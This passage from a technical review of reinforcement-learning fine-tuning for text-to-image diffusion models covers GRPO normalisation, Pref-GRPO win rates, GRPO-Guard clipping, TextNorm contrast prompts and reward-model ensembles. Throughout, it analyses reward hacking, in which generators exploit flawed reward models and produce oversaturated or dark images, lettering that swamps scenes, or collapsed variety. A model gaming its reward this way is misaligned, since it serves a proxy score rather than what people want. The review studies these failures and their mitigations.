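A second reward measured how much the prompt helped the generator denoise its image, which removed most of the effect of complexity. It still ranked only 60% of the GenEval pairs correctly, about as many as in the example with a correlation of 0.32. Yet training on it alone raised the GenEval score to 0.706 and text accuracy to 0.704. Weak rewards can evidently work when their errors don't follow a feature that is easy to change. However, a public model that other researchers had trained on confidence did not deteriorate in the same way and scored 0.692 on GenEval, so the damage also depends on details of the training.

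Reward models trained on human preferences also have systematic errors. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2 in the Pref-GRPO experiments, image quality collapsed at around step 160, with heavily oversaturated colours, while the HPSv2 score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark. Purely random errors would not push images for so many different prompts in the same direction.

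### How equally good outputs disappear

Oversaturation is visible in a single image. A small systematic error can also do damage that no single image reveals, by removing some of the valid outputs for a prompt. The effect follows from the objective with a KL penalty. For one prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Now define a new distribution,

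$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $R(x)$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best possible policy. Under it, the relative frequency of two outputs $a$ and $b$ is

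$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

Suppose two valid outputs are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model overrates the first by 0.02. With $\beta=0.01$, the best policy produces the first $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often as the second. If these were the only two outputs, the generator would produce the overrated one 88% of the time. With $\beta=0.04$ the ratio would be only about 1.6 to 1, and with $\beta=0.001$ it would be nearly 500 million to 1.

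*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that reinforcement learning can lose variety even when the optimiser works perfectly. In the paper's example, a reward gap of 0.1 with $\beta=0.001$ makes one output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another. When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential equals 1 and their relative frequency stays the same as in the reference model. A perfect reward model that gave all valid outputs the same score would therefore preserve their original proportions, so outputs that were rare before training would stay rare.

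*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. This result and the earlier one are both correct, because a probability can be above zero and still be so small, such as $10^{-43}$, that no user will ever see the output.

These ratios come from raw rewards, and GRPO's normalisation makes the pressure stronger. When $\sigma=0.02$, dividing by $\sigma$ turns a reward gap of 0.02 into a gap of 1. If $\sigma$ stayed at 0.02, the exponent at $\beta=0.01$ would be 100 instead of 2. In practice $\sigma$ changes during training, and developers stop long before the generator reaches the optimal policy, so the formula shows the direction of training but not the output frequencies of a trained generator.

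DanceGRPO omits the KL penalty by default. Without it, a generator maximizes its average reward by always producing the single top-scoring output, even if that output scores only slightly higher than the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and notes that a KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning. The paper instead proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that the generator learns to produce outputs with probability proportional to their rewards.

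Rewards of 0.29 and 0.27 would then give a ratio of only 1.07 to 1. But ratios are meaningful only if the reward has a meaningful zero, and Bradley-Terry scores don't have one. Adding 10 to both rewards would make the ratio almost exactly 1 to 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose choosing a threshold for what counts as good and adjusting the rewards above it so that the best policy produces all good outputs equally often. This would also remove the effect of reward errors among outputs above the threshold, but a valid output that the reward model wrongly scored below it would not benefit. They tested the method on language models and on models that generate molecules. Applying it to image generators would be harder because it uses the reference model's probability of each finished output, which nobody can compute exactly for a diffusion model.

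Image generators lose variety during this kind of training. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO reached high HPS-v2.1 scores, but diversity dropped markedly. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026), Flow-GRPO's outputs became less diverse even though the policy's entropy, a standard measure of its randomness, stayed constant.

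The entropy stays constant because the sampler adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise at each step, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance. The network can steer all its paths towards similar images without changing that variance. A bonus for higher entropy would be the natural remedy, but it therefore has no effect.

Neither finding shows that reward errors caused the loss. A real difference in quality would concentrate the generator on the better outputs in the same way, and users may want that. To tell the two causes apart, people would have to judge whether the outputs that disappeared were as good as those that remained.

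### Ranking outputs instead of scoring them

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons. A pairwise reward model looks at every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. The reward of image $i$ is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}(x^i\succ x^j).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if image $i$ wins against image $j$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes advantages from the win rates as usual.

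Wang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Flow-GRPO on FLUX, using 5,000 training prompts and groups of eight. They measured text alignment with GenEval and with their own benchmark, UniGenBench, in which a commercial vision-language model checks each requirement of the prompt. ImageReward and PickScore were held-out metrics. The table also includes a variant that kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but turned its scores into win rates:

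| FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 22.91 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 23.02 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, and Wang and colleagues report that it avoided both the oversaturated and the dark images. However, the measures can be misleading. ImageReward and PickScore both rose for the generator in the HPSv2 row, although its images were visibly oversaturated.

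Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than training on UnifiedReward scores did. The variant that switched to win rates but kept UnifiedReward as the scorer gained only 0.70 of those points. The other 5.14 came with better judgements from a new reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images directly. Wang and colleagues still call the switch to win rates the key stabilising factor because it was enough to remove much of the dark drift, and their example images support that claim.

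Their explanation of why win rates help is also incomplete. They argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so a group no longer has a tiny standard deviation. But GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform stretching. The two groups at the start of this section have the same ranking, so they have the same win rates and would again receive identical advantages.

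In a group of eight images with a consistent ranking and no ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. After normalisation, the best image has an advantage of about 1.53 and the worst about −1.53. Eight equally good images would get the same spread of advantages if the reward model ranked them consistently.

Ranking limits the influence of a single extreme score. If a reward model wrongly gives one image in a group of eight a huge score, that image's advantage can reach 2.65 under ordinary GRPO, compared with 1.53 under Pref-GRPO. Comparing similar images directly may also be more accurate than scoring them separately, which would reduce the error $n$ in the correlation formula.

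Wang and colleagues tested the method's tolerance of errors by reversing a random 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, and GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12. Theory predicts a small loss, because random reversals change an expected win rate from $w$ to $0.1+0.8w$, which preserves the ranking, and normalisation restores most of the lost spread.

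The test therefore covers only random error, not a consistent preference for dark images. Wang and colleagues describe 10% as roughly the rate at which people disagree about images, but Xu and colleagues found a rate of about 35%, and Ma and colleagues found about 24%.

Comparing every pair also takes more computation. With groups of eight, each training step needed 112 comparisons instead of 32 scores, and computing the rewards took 7 seconds instead of 3. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

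### Removing the standard deviation

A cheaper response is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper mainly about applying the KL penalty only to outputs with uncertain rewards, tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One set of generators learned to render text, with an automatic text reader as the reward, and another learned from GenEval's object detector. HPSv3 was a held-out metric:

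| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text accuracy (trained on text) | HPSv3 (trained on text) | GenEval (trained on GenEval) | HPSv3 (trained on GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Same, without the division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Without the division, KL penalty of 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |

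Removing the division recovered about 13% of the lost HPSv3 score on text rendering and 6% on GenEval, while barely lowering the proxy reward. Image variety, measured by how far apart a vision model places the images for one prompt, also rose slightly but remained below its original level. Adding the KL penalty had a much larger effect and raised HPSv3 above its starting value, but the proxy reward was lower after the same number of steps. He and colleagues conclude that removing the division is useful but insufficient.

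The experiment tests the illusory advantage only indirectly, because both rewards follow fixed rules. The text reader was mostly right about whether the images contained the requested words, but it didn't measure background blur or noise, and the images got worse in those respects. This kind of reward hacking shows that the reward omits criteria people care about, not that the prompt was ambiguous or that a learned score was uncertain. A direct test would repeat the comparison with a learned reward such as HPSv2, whose scores within a group lie close together.

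According to Lee and colleagues, the code for Flow-GRPO subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, which covers many prompts. This compromise keeps near-ties from counting as much as clear results. If the batch standard deviation is 0.05, the top image in the near-tied group has an advantage of $0.001/0.05=0.02$ instead of 1.41, while the top image in the other group has an advantage of 8.

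The batch-wide standard deviation includes differences between the average scores of different prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine, so the size of an update depends partly on which prompts share a batch. Using it also complicates the case for the illusory advantage, because Wang and colleagues analysed division by the group's own standard deviation but ran their comparisons with Flow-GRPO. If those runs used the batch-wide version, the amplification of near-ties can't explain why the images went dark or oversaturated.

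### A failure of clipping

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, in which the problem arises after the algorithm has computed the advantages. GRPO's clip sets an upper limit on the probability ratio for outputs with a positive advantage and a lower limit for the others, so it restricts both groups equally only if the ratios are centred on 1.

With Gaussian denoising steps, they tend to fall below it. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the mean next images under the old and updated generators, $\sigma_t$ the strength of the sampler's noise and $\Delta t$ the size of the step. Then

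$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}.$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero, so the second term does too. The first term is always negative, and larger updates make it more negative. It also depends on the noise strength, which makes the ratios vary much more at some denoising steps than at others.

In their Flow-GRPO runs, Wang and colleagues found that no ratio exceeded the upper clipping limit at any step, while many fell below the lower limit at the last step. Clipping therefore restrained updates against low-scoring outputs but never updates in favour of high-scoring ones, including any that the reward model had overrated.

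GRPO-Guard cancels the negative term and rescales what remains so that one clipping range suits every step. It also adjusts the weight of each step, because gradients differed by a factor of about 20 between steps. The researchers trained without a KL penalty and tracked a "gold score" alongside the proxy reward. This is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1:

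| Generator and reward | Proxy: original method | Proxy: GRPO-Guard | Gold: original method | Gold: GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

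The original method was Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX. At nearly the same proxy score, GRPO-Guard had the higher gold score in every case. GRPO-Guard eliminated almost all of the loss for Stable Diffusion on text but only about a third on GenEval. The gold score is itself fallible because its three components are learned reward models. As a check, people compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks and favoured GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall.

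Four of the five comparisons again use rule-based rewards, so omitted criteria cause much of the damage that GRPO-Guard prevents. In the text runs, for example, lettering gradually took over the pictures while the rest of the scene disappeared. Better clipping slows this down but doesn't make the reward account for the rest of the scene. The GRPO-Guard runs also used lower learning rates than the originals, which may explain part of the difference, although the similar proxy scores suggest that these runs didn't simply train less.

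The clipping explanation and the illusory advantage can both be true. Normalisation determines how strongly training favours an output, and clipping determines when training stops favouring it further. An output whose reward is nearly tied with the others could receive an inflated advantage, and clipping could then fail to stop the update. Training on a learned reward with each correction alone, with both, and with neither would show how much each one contributes.

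Neither correction changes the reward, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't eliminate hacking caused by flaws in the reward model. Their PickScore run also shows that average scores can easily hide the damage. Ordinary Flow-GRPO raised the gold score by 16% in that run, but the generator drew nearly the same face from different starting noise and distorted people's bodies.

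## What do contrasting prompts reveal about a reward model's confidence?

Researchers can check how informative a score is before training on it, instead of changing the update. Suppose a picture scores highly for the prompt "two dogs". The score may depend on the number of dogs or only on their presence. Scoring the same picture for "three dogs" helps show which. If the second score is nearly as high, the reward model can barely distinguish the two prompts.

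In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) turned this check into a reward, using a method they call textual normalization, or TextNorm. It appeared about a year before Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO.

### From scores to confidence

Let $r(c_0,x)$ be the reward model's score for image $x$ under its own prompt $c_0$, and let $c_1,\dots,c_m$ be contrast prompts, which are worded similarly but mean something else. TextNorm replaces the score with a softmax over all the prompts:

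$$r^{C}(c_0,x)=\frac{e^{r(c_0,x)/\tau}}{e^{r(c_0,x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(c_j,x)/\tau}}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when the image's own prompt scores far above every contrasting prompt. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large that lead must be.

For example, with $\tau=0.1$, an image that scores 1.2 for "two dogs", 1.1 for "three dogs" and 0.2 for "two cats" has a normalised reward of $1/(1+e^{-1}+e^{-10})\approx0.73$ for "two dogs". A second image that scores 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same prompts gets $1/(1+e^{-7}+e^{-9})\approx0.999$. The first image has the higher raw score for "two dogs", but TextNorm ranks the second image higher.

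The right temperature depends on the reward model. Kim and colleagues report a sample image's scores for the prompt "a deer and an orange" and four contrasting prompts. ImageReward's scores range from −0.028 to 1.750, but PickScore's range only from 0.207 to 0.236. With $\tau=0.1$, the normalised ImageReward score would be 0.95, while the normalised PickScore would be 0.22, barely above the 0.20 that each of five tied prompts would get.

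These values are not calibrated probabilities, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix how scores for "two dogs" relate to scores for "three dogs". With a single contrast, an arbitrary offset between the two prompts would change every image's confidence but not the order of the images. With several contrasts, such offsets could also change the order, because they would give some contrasts more weight than others.

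TextNorm cancels out anything that raises an image's score equally under all the prompts. If a reward model overrates saturated colours whatever the prompt, this removes the error, but it also removes real differences in visual quality that affect all the scores equally.

### Choosing the contrasts

In principle the sum should cover every prompt with a different meaning, but that is impossible, so Kim and colleagues use only prompts close to the original. They leave out unrelated prompts on the grounds that these rarely score highly and so add little to the sum. For simple prompts, a rule produces the contrasts, such as other numbers of deer for "three deer." For the rest, GPT-4 writes the contrasts, guided by examples of mistakes that generators often make. One example pairs "A blue bird and a brown bear" with "Two bears, both brown, no blue bird."

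Some of the published contrasts are much less close to the prompt. For "A heart made of chocolate", they include "a star made of caramel" and "a moon made of licorice", which change both the shape and the material. None of the twenty contrasts for this prompt describes a heart made of something else, which is the mistake a generator might plausibly make. A long list also takes more computation. With twenty contrasts and two reward models, each image needs 42 scores.

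### Testing the scores against people

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called Text-Image Alignment Assessment (TIA2) to test whether reward models can recognise images that match their prompts. It has 550 prompts and 27,500 images, 50 per prompt, all from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts form three sets:

- 100 varied prompts from existing collections
- 150 counting prompts, covering one to six of each of 25 objects
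- 300 composition prompts, one for each pair of those objects

Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided the label. They called about 42% of the images good.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. The table also includes BLIP-2, a pretrained vision-language model that, like CLIP, has had no training on human preferences:

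| AUROC on TIA2 | Varied prompts | Counting | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm's lead is largest on counting, where near misses are easy to write. But the TextNorm row uses contrasts and also combines ImageReward and PickScore, while every other row shows a single model.

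For the combination, Kim and colleagues normalise each model's scores and average them. On the varied and counting prompts they also subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_\lambda=\bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Here $r_i$ is the normalised score from model $i$, $\bar r$ is the average over the $k$ models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two models give 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the variance 0.04, so with $\lambda=1$ the reward is 0.66. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25.

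In an ablation over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Adding contrasts written by a language model raised it to 0.780, and then adding the ensemble raised it to 0.822. The contrasts therefore account for 0.016 of the 0.058 gain, and the ensemble for the rest. Kim and colleagues do not report results for the ensemble without contrasts, so the ensemble might have done nearly as well without them. The variance penalty cannot explain all of the ensemble's gain, because the 300 composition prompts used a plain average.

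Using random prompts as contrasts lowered the AUROC to 0.641, well below that of PickScore alone. Random prompts would cancel a preference for saturated colours as well as carefully chosen prompts do, so cancelling such preferences can't explain TextNorm's advantage. A picture's score for an unrelated prompt is probably mostly noise, and subtracting noise makes the ranking worse.

The averages also hide failures on individual prompts. For "two dogs", ImageReward had an AUROC of 0.98 and PickScore 0.63, but TextNorm, which combines them, had 0.49. For "three dogs", the figures were 0.57, 0.86 and 0.95, in the same order. Each figure is based on only 50 images, so some of this variation is chance. Kim and colleagues also lightly tuned the temperature and the penalty on TIA2 itself, which probably inflates TextNorm's results.

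### Training with TextNorm

Kim and colleagues then used TextNorm to select images and to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. The simplest test was best-of-n sampling, which generates 16, 64 or 256 images and keeps those with the highest reward. On 90 prompts from TIA2, annotators judging how well images matched the text preferred TextNorm's choices two to three times as often as those of ImageReward or PickScore. Image quality was similar or slightly worse.

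The training tests used only 30 prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the generator made 100 images per prompt and trained on the ten with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning used DDPO. Three annotators then compared 60 sets of four images from the trained generators, two sets per prompt.

After supervised fine-tuning, the generator trained on TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on text match as the original generator, the version trained on ImageReward, or the version trained on PickScore. Its image quality was about the same or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in text match was even larger, but its image quality was worse.

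Kim and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the loss of quality. TIA2's annotators judged mainly whether an image matched its prompt, and their labels were used to set TextNorm's parameters. The formula could also be a cause, because it cancels out any visual quality that raises all the scores equally. Supervised fine-tuning could hide this weakness, since the generator learned only from the original model's images, whereas reinforcement learning can move the generator further from them. Adding a separate reward for image quality, as Kim and colleagues suggest, would address both causes.

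The evidence that TextNorm helps with training is weaker than the evidence that it helps with scoring. All 30 prompts came from the benchmark used to set TextNorm's parameters, so the results don't show how well it works on new prompts. The researchers also used each reward to decide when to stop its own training run, picking the earliest checkpoint at which the most images scored higher than the original generator's on that reward. TextNorm may therefore have helped by guiding the updates, by leading to a better stopping point, or both.

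### When a contrast is also true

TextNorm assumes that a contrast prompt describes a wrong image, but some of the published contrasts also describe correct ones. For "An umbrella on top of a spoon", one contrast is "A spoon.", which also describes every correct picture. If a correct picture scores 1.0 for its own prompt and 0.9 for "A spoon.", its normalised reward with $\tau=0.1$ is at most 0.73.

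How often this happens depends on the reward model. The sample image that ImageReward scored at 1.750 for "a deer and an orange" scored only −0.028 for "a deer", so that contrast barely penalized the image. Such contrasts will do little harm if the reward model gives low scores to incomplete descriptions.

A contrast that fits only some of the correct images causes a different problem, because it lowers the reward for those images. One published contrast for "A red car and a white sheep" is "A red car and a dominant white sheep among the gray ones." A picture of a red car next to a white sheep in a grey flock satisfies the original prompt, but the contrast lowers its reward without penalising a picture of the car with only the white sheep. Training would then make one valid output rarer for no reason that a user would recognise.

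### Ambiguity inside the prompt

Contrasting prompts also fail to detect when a prompt has several readings. For "a bat on a table", a language model might write the contrasts "a bat on a chair" and "two bats on a table". A picture of the animal and a picture of a baseball bat could both match the original prompt much better than either contrast, so both would get a reward near 1, and the rewards would not show that users disagree about which one they want. Adding "a baseball bat on a table" as a contrast would only lower the reward for the picture of the baseball bat, which is also a valid reading.

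The softmax does help in one way here, by shrinking the gap between the two pictures. Suppose the animal scores 1.2, the baseball bat scores 0.9, and a single contrasting prompt scores 0.2 for both pictures. With $\tau=0.1$, the rewards are 0.99995 and 0.9991, so the gap falls from 0.3 to less than 0.001. But in a group of only such pictures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge the gap again.

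A reward model can also be wrong when a picture scores much higher for its own prompt than for the contrasting prompts. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts for a given number of animals, it learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. The vision-language model used for the reward treated the written number as the count. Contrasting prompts with other numbers might not reveal this error, because a picture with "six" written on it could score high for six animals and low for five.

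### How later methods use contrasts

Later researchers still score one output under two prompts but change what the prompts contrast. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds words for a wanted quality, such as realism, to one copy of the prompt and words for an unwanted quality to the other copy. The reward is the difference between the two scores. The paper trains the generator by following the reward model's gradient directly, without GRPO.

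Training FLUX on HPS-v2.1 with contrasting prompts raised the share of images that people rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9% on 500 prompts. The same training procedure without the contrast reached only 5.9%, so the gain came from the contrast. The GenEval score fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665.

This is almost the reverse of the TextNorm result, and the same cancellation could explain both. TextNorm compares prompts that differ in content, so text match improves while quality can suffer. Shen and colleagues keep the content the same and vary the style, which improves realism but not text match. Their method also deliberately narrows the range of valid outputs. A watercolour is a valid response to "a dog running on a beach", but a contrast that favours realism would lower its reward. The control words work best when they are common in the reward model's training data. "Cyberpunk",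 which is rare there, produced grid-like artefacts.

Lee and colleagues use an empty prompt as the contrast in their second reward, which is based on how much the prompt helps with denoising. An empty prompt describes nothing, so it can't accidentally describe a correct output, but it also doesn't target any particular mistake, such as a wrong count.

Pan, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *FocusDiff*, address contrasting captions that also fit the image. They collected about 200,000 pairs of similar images with similar captions, and used a vision-language model to discard any pair in which a caption also fitted the other image. Outputs for both captions share one GRPO group. Early in training, the group often also includes the two original images, each scored under both captions, so each appears once as a correct answer and once as a mistake.

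They tested this on Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by removing noise. The full method scored 0.85 on GenEval, compared with 0.84 when each group contained outputs for only one caption. On PairComp, their own benchmark of similar prompts, it scored 83.5, compared with 79.8, but the vision-language model that judges PairComp also supplied the training reward. The filter is also limited because it checks the original images, not those the generator makes. If one caption in a group is much harder than the other, most of its outputs may fall below the shared mean, even the better ones.

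Contrasting captions can also replace the reward model. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes generators directly on pairs of captions written by a language model, without human preference labels. It reports consistent improvements over its baselines and names more varied negative captions as a goal for future work.

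*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) first uses a language model to classify the prompt, then applies the reward for meeting exact constraints only if the prompt is strict. This could avoid imposing arbitrary requirements on open-ended prompts, although it doesn't show which reading a user had in mind.

None of these later studies retests TextNorm itself on a current generator. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), which trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, compares its reward with CLIP similarity, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, UnifiedReward and several general vision-language models, but not with TextNorm.

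## How is disagreement among reward models used to limit updates?

Besides testing a single reward model with contrasting prompts, one can compare its score with the scores that other reward models give the same output. A set of reward models used this way is called an ensemble. A high score is more likely to be right when several models agree on it, and training can limit the influence of an image that only one model rates highly. TextNorm's variance penalty used an ensemble to adjust scores, and later methods use disagreement to decide which outputs to reject or give less influence.

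### Why reward models disagree, and why they sometimes don't

Reward models trained on different data should disagree most where they have to extrapolate. For example, two networks trained on different samples of ordinary photographs will give similar scores to a new ordinary photograph. But if neither was trained on pictures in which giant lettering covers the scene, their scores for such a picture depend on arbitrary factors, such as each network's starting weights, and can differ widely.

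In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in language models. They pretrained five copies of the same network with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data the models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement.

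An ensemble can also agree on a mistake. Write model $k$'s score for output $x$ as

$$r_k(x)=q(x)+b(x)+u_k(x),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $u_k$ is model $k$'s own error, with mean zero and variance $v(x)$. If the individual errors are independent, the average of $K$ models has an expected squared error of $b^2+v/K$. Adding models shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The spread between the models depends only on their individual errors, so it gives no sign of $b$. If $b=0.1$ and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores will cluster tightly around the wrong value.

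Shared errors are common because reward models share training data, pretrained networks or both. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble and found that about half its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. The ensemble did not prevent this because all its members scored lists too highly. Models with different pretraining made a better ensemble than models that differed only in fine-tuning. When each ensemble was used to pick the best summaries, a larger reward model scored the picks above the original generator's summaries 90% of the time for the first ensemble and 87.3% for the second, compared with 85.3% for a single model.

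Image reward models also share a weakness in detecting visible defects, so averaging them won't reliably catch an extra limb. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. With ties counted as half, ImageReward scored the defect-free image higher in 68% of pairs, UnifiedReward in 65%, HPS in 53%, and Aesthetic Score, which predicts visual appeal, in 42%.

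Disagreement among reward models also doesn't detect ambiguous prompts. If people split 60 to 40 between two images for "a bat on a table", every model trained on enough of their choices will learn the same score gap, so the models will agree closely even though the people don't. Ensemble disagreement therefore measures only model uncertainty, and does so incompletely.

### Rejecting uncertain outputs

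The simplest use of an ensemble of reward models is to reject any reward on which the models disagree. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (Gadot, Gal and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system called FlowRL. FlowRL trains a language model to write workflows for ComfyUI, an open-source tool in which users connect image generators, upscalers and other components. The generators' weights stay fixed.

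Running a complex workflow can take about a minute, which is too slow for training. Gadot and colleagues therefore trained surrogate reward models that predict the finished image's score from the text of the prompt and workflow alone. They used seven surrogates, each fitted to a different split of the data. For prompt $p$ and workflow $f$, let $\mu$ be the mean of their predictions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The reward is

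$$R(p,f)=\begin{cases}\mu(p,f) & \text{if }\sigma(p,f)\le\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set to 0.08. The surrogates learned from only 330 scored workflows, while the language model can write endless new ones, so extrapolation is a serious risk. All seven start from the same pretrained network, however, and the results from language models suggest that this makes them less varied than they could be.

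FlowRL scored 0.61 on GenEval, the same as ComfyGen, an earlier system that also used a language model to choose workflows. SDXL, a standard image generator, scored 0.55 on its own. On prompts from an image-sharing site, HPSv2 scored FlowRL's image higher than ComfyGen's 60% of the time. FlowRL also wrote new workflows, whereas 94% of ComfyGen's were copies from its training data.

The threshold's contribution is less clear. Without it, the win rate against ComfyGen was 57% instead of 60%, which is within the noise. In a direct comparison with the full system, the version without a threshold won 45% of the time, with a standard error of 2.2 points, which is some evidence that the threshold helps. A version with a single surrogate, for which $\sigma$ is always zero, won only 33% against the full system, so averaging may matter more than rejecting. But a version with five surrogates won only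 36% against the full system, even though it did nearly as well against ComfyGen as the full system did, so the results are hard to reconcile.

### Why a reward of zero is not neutral

A reward of zero might seem to remove an uncertain output from training, but GRPO compares rewards within a group, so the zero counts as a result. Take four workflows with mean predicted scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.75, and suppose the surrogates disagree about the last one. The advantages then depend on how training treats it:

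| | A | B | C | D (uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Advantage without a threshold | 1.18 | −0.17 | −1.52 | 0.51 |
| Advantage when D's reward is zero | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −1.69 |
| Advantage when D is left out | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | none |

Setting D's reward to zero pushes the language model strongly away from D, even though D may be good. It also changes the lesson from the other three. C is the worst workflow that the surrogates agree about, yet its advantage becomes positive because the zero drags down the group's mean. (FlowRL adds a second reward for individual parts of a workflow, so its actual advantages are more complicated.)

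The effect also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Some reward models, such as ImageReward, give negative scores. If three outputs scored −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, an uncertain fourth output with a reward of zero would rank highest. If the surrogates disagree on every output in a group, every reward is zero and the group has no effect. Excluding the uncertain output from the mean and standard deviation, as in the last row, would be neutral in every case.

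Gadot and colleagues deliberately chose a reward of zero as a pessimistic rule to keep the language model away from workflows the surrogates can't score reliably. The rule can also penalize good but unusual workflows, since these are the most likely to cause disagreement. The sharp threshold is also arbitrary, since a workflow with $\sigma=0.079$ keeps its full reward and one with $\sigma=0.081$ gets none.

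Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three softer rules for combining the scores of five reward models for a language model: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean offers the least protection, because one model's very high score can still raise it. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement and used a much larger reward model, instead of people, to judge the results.

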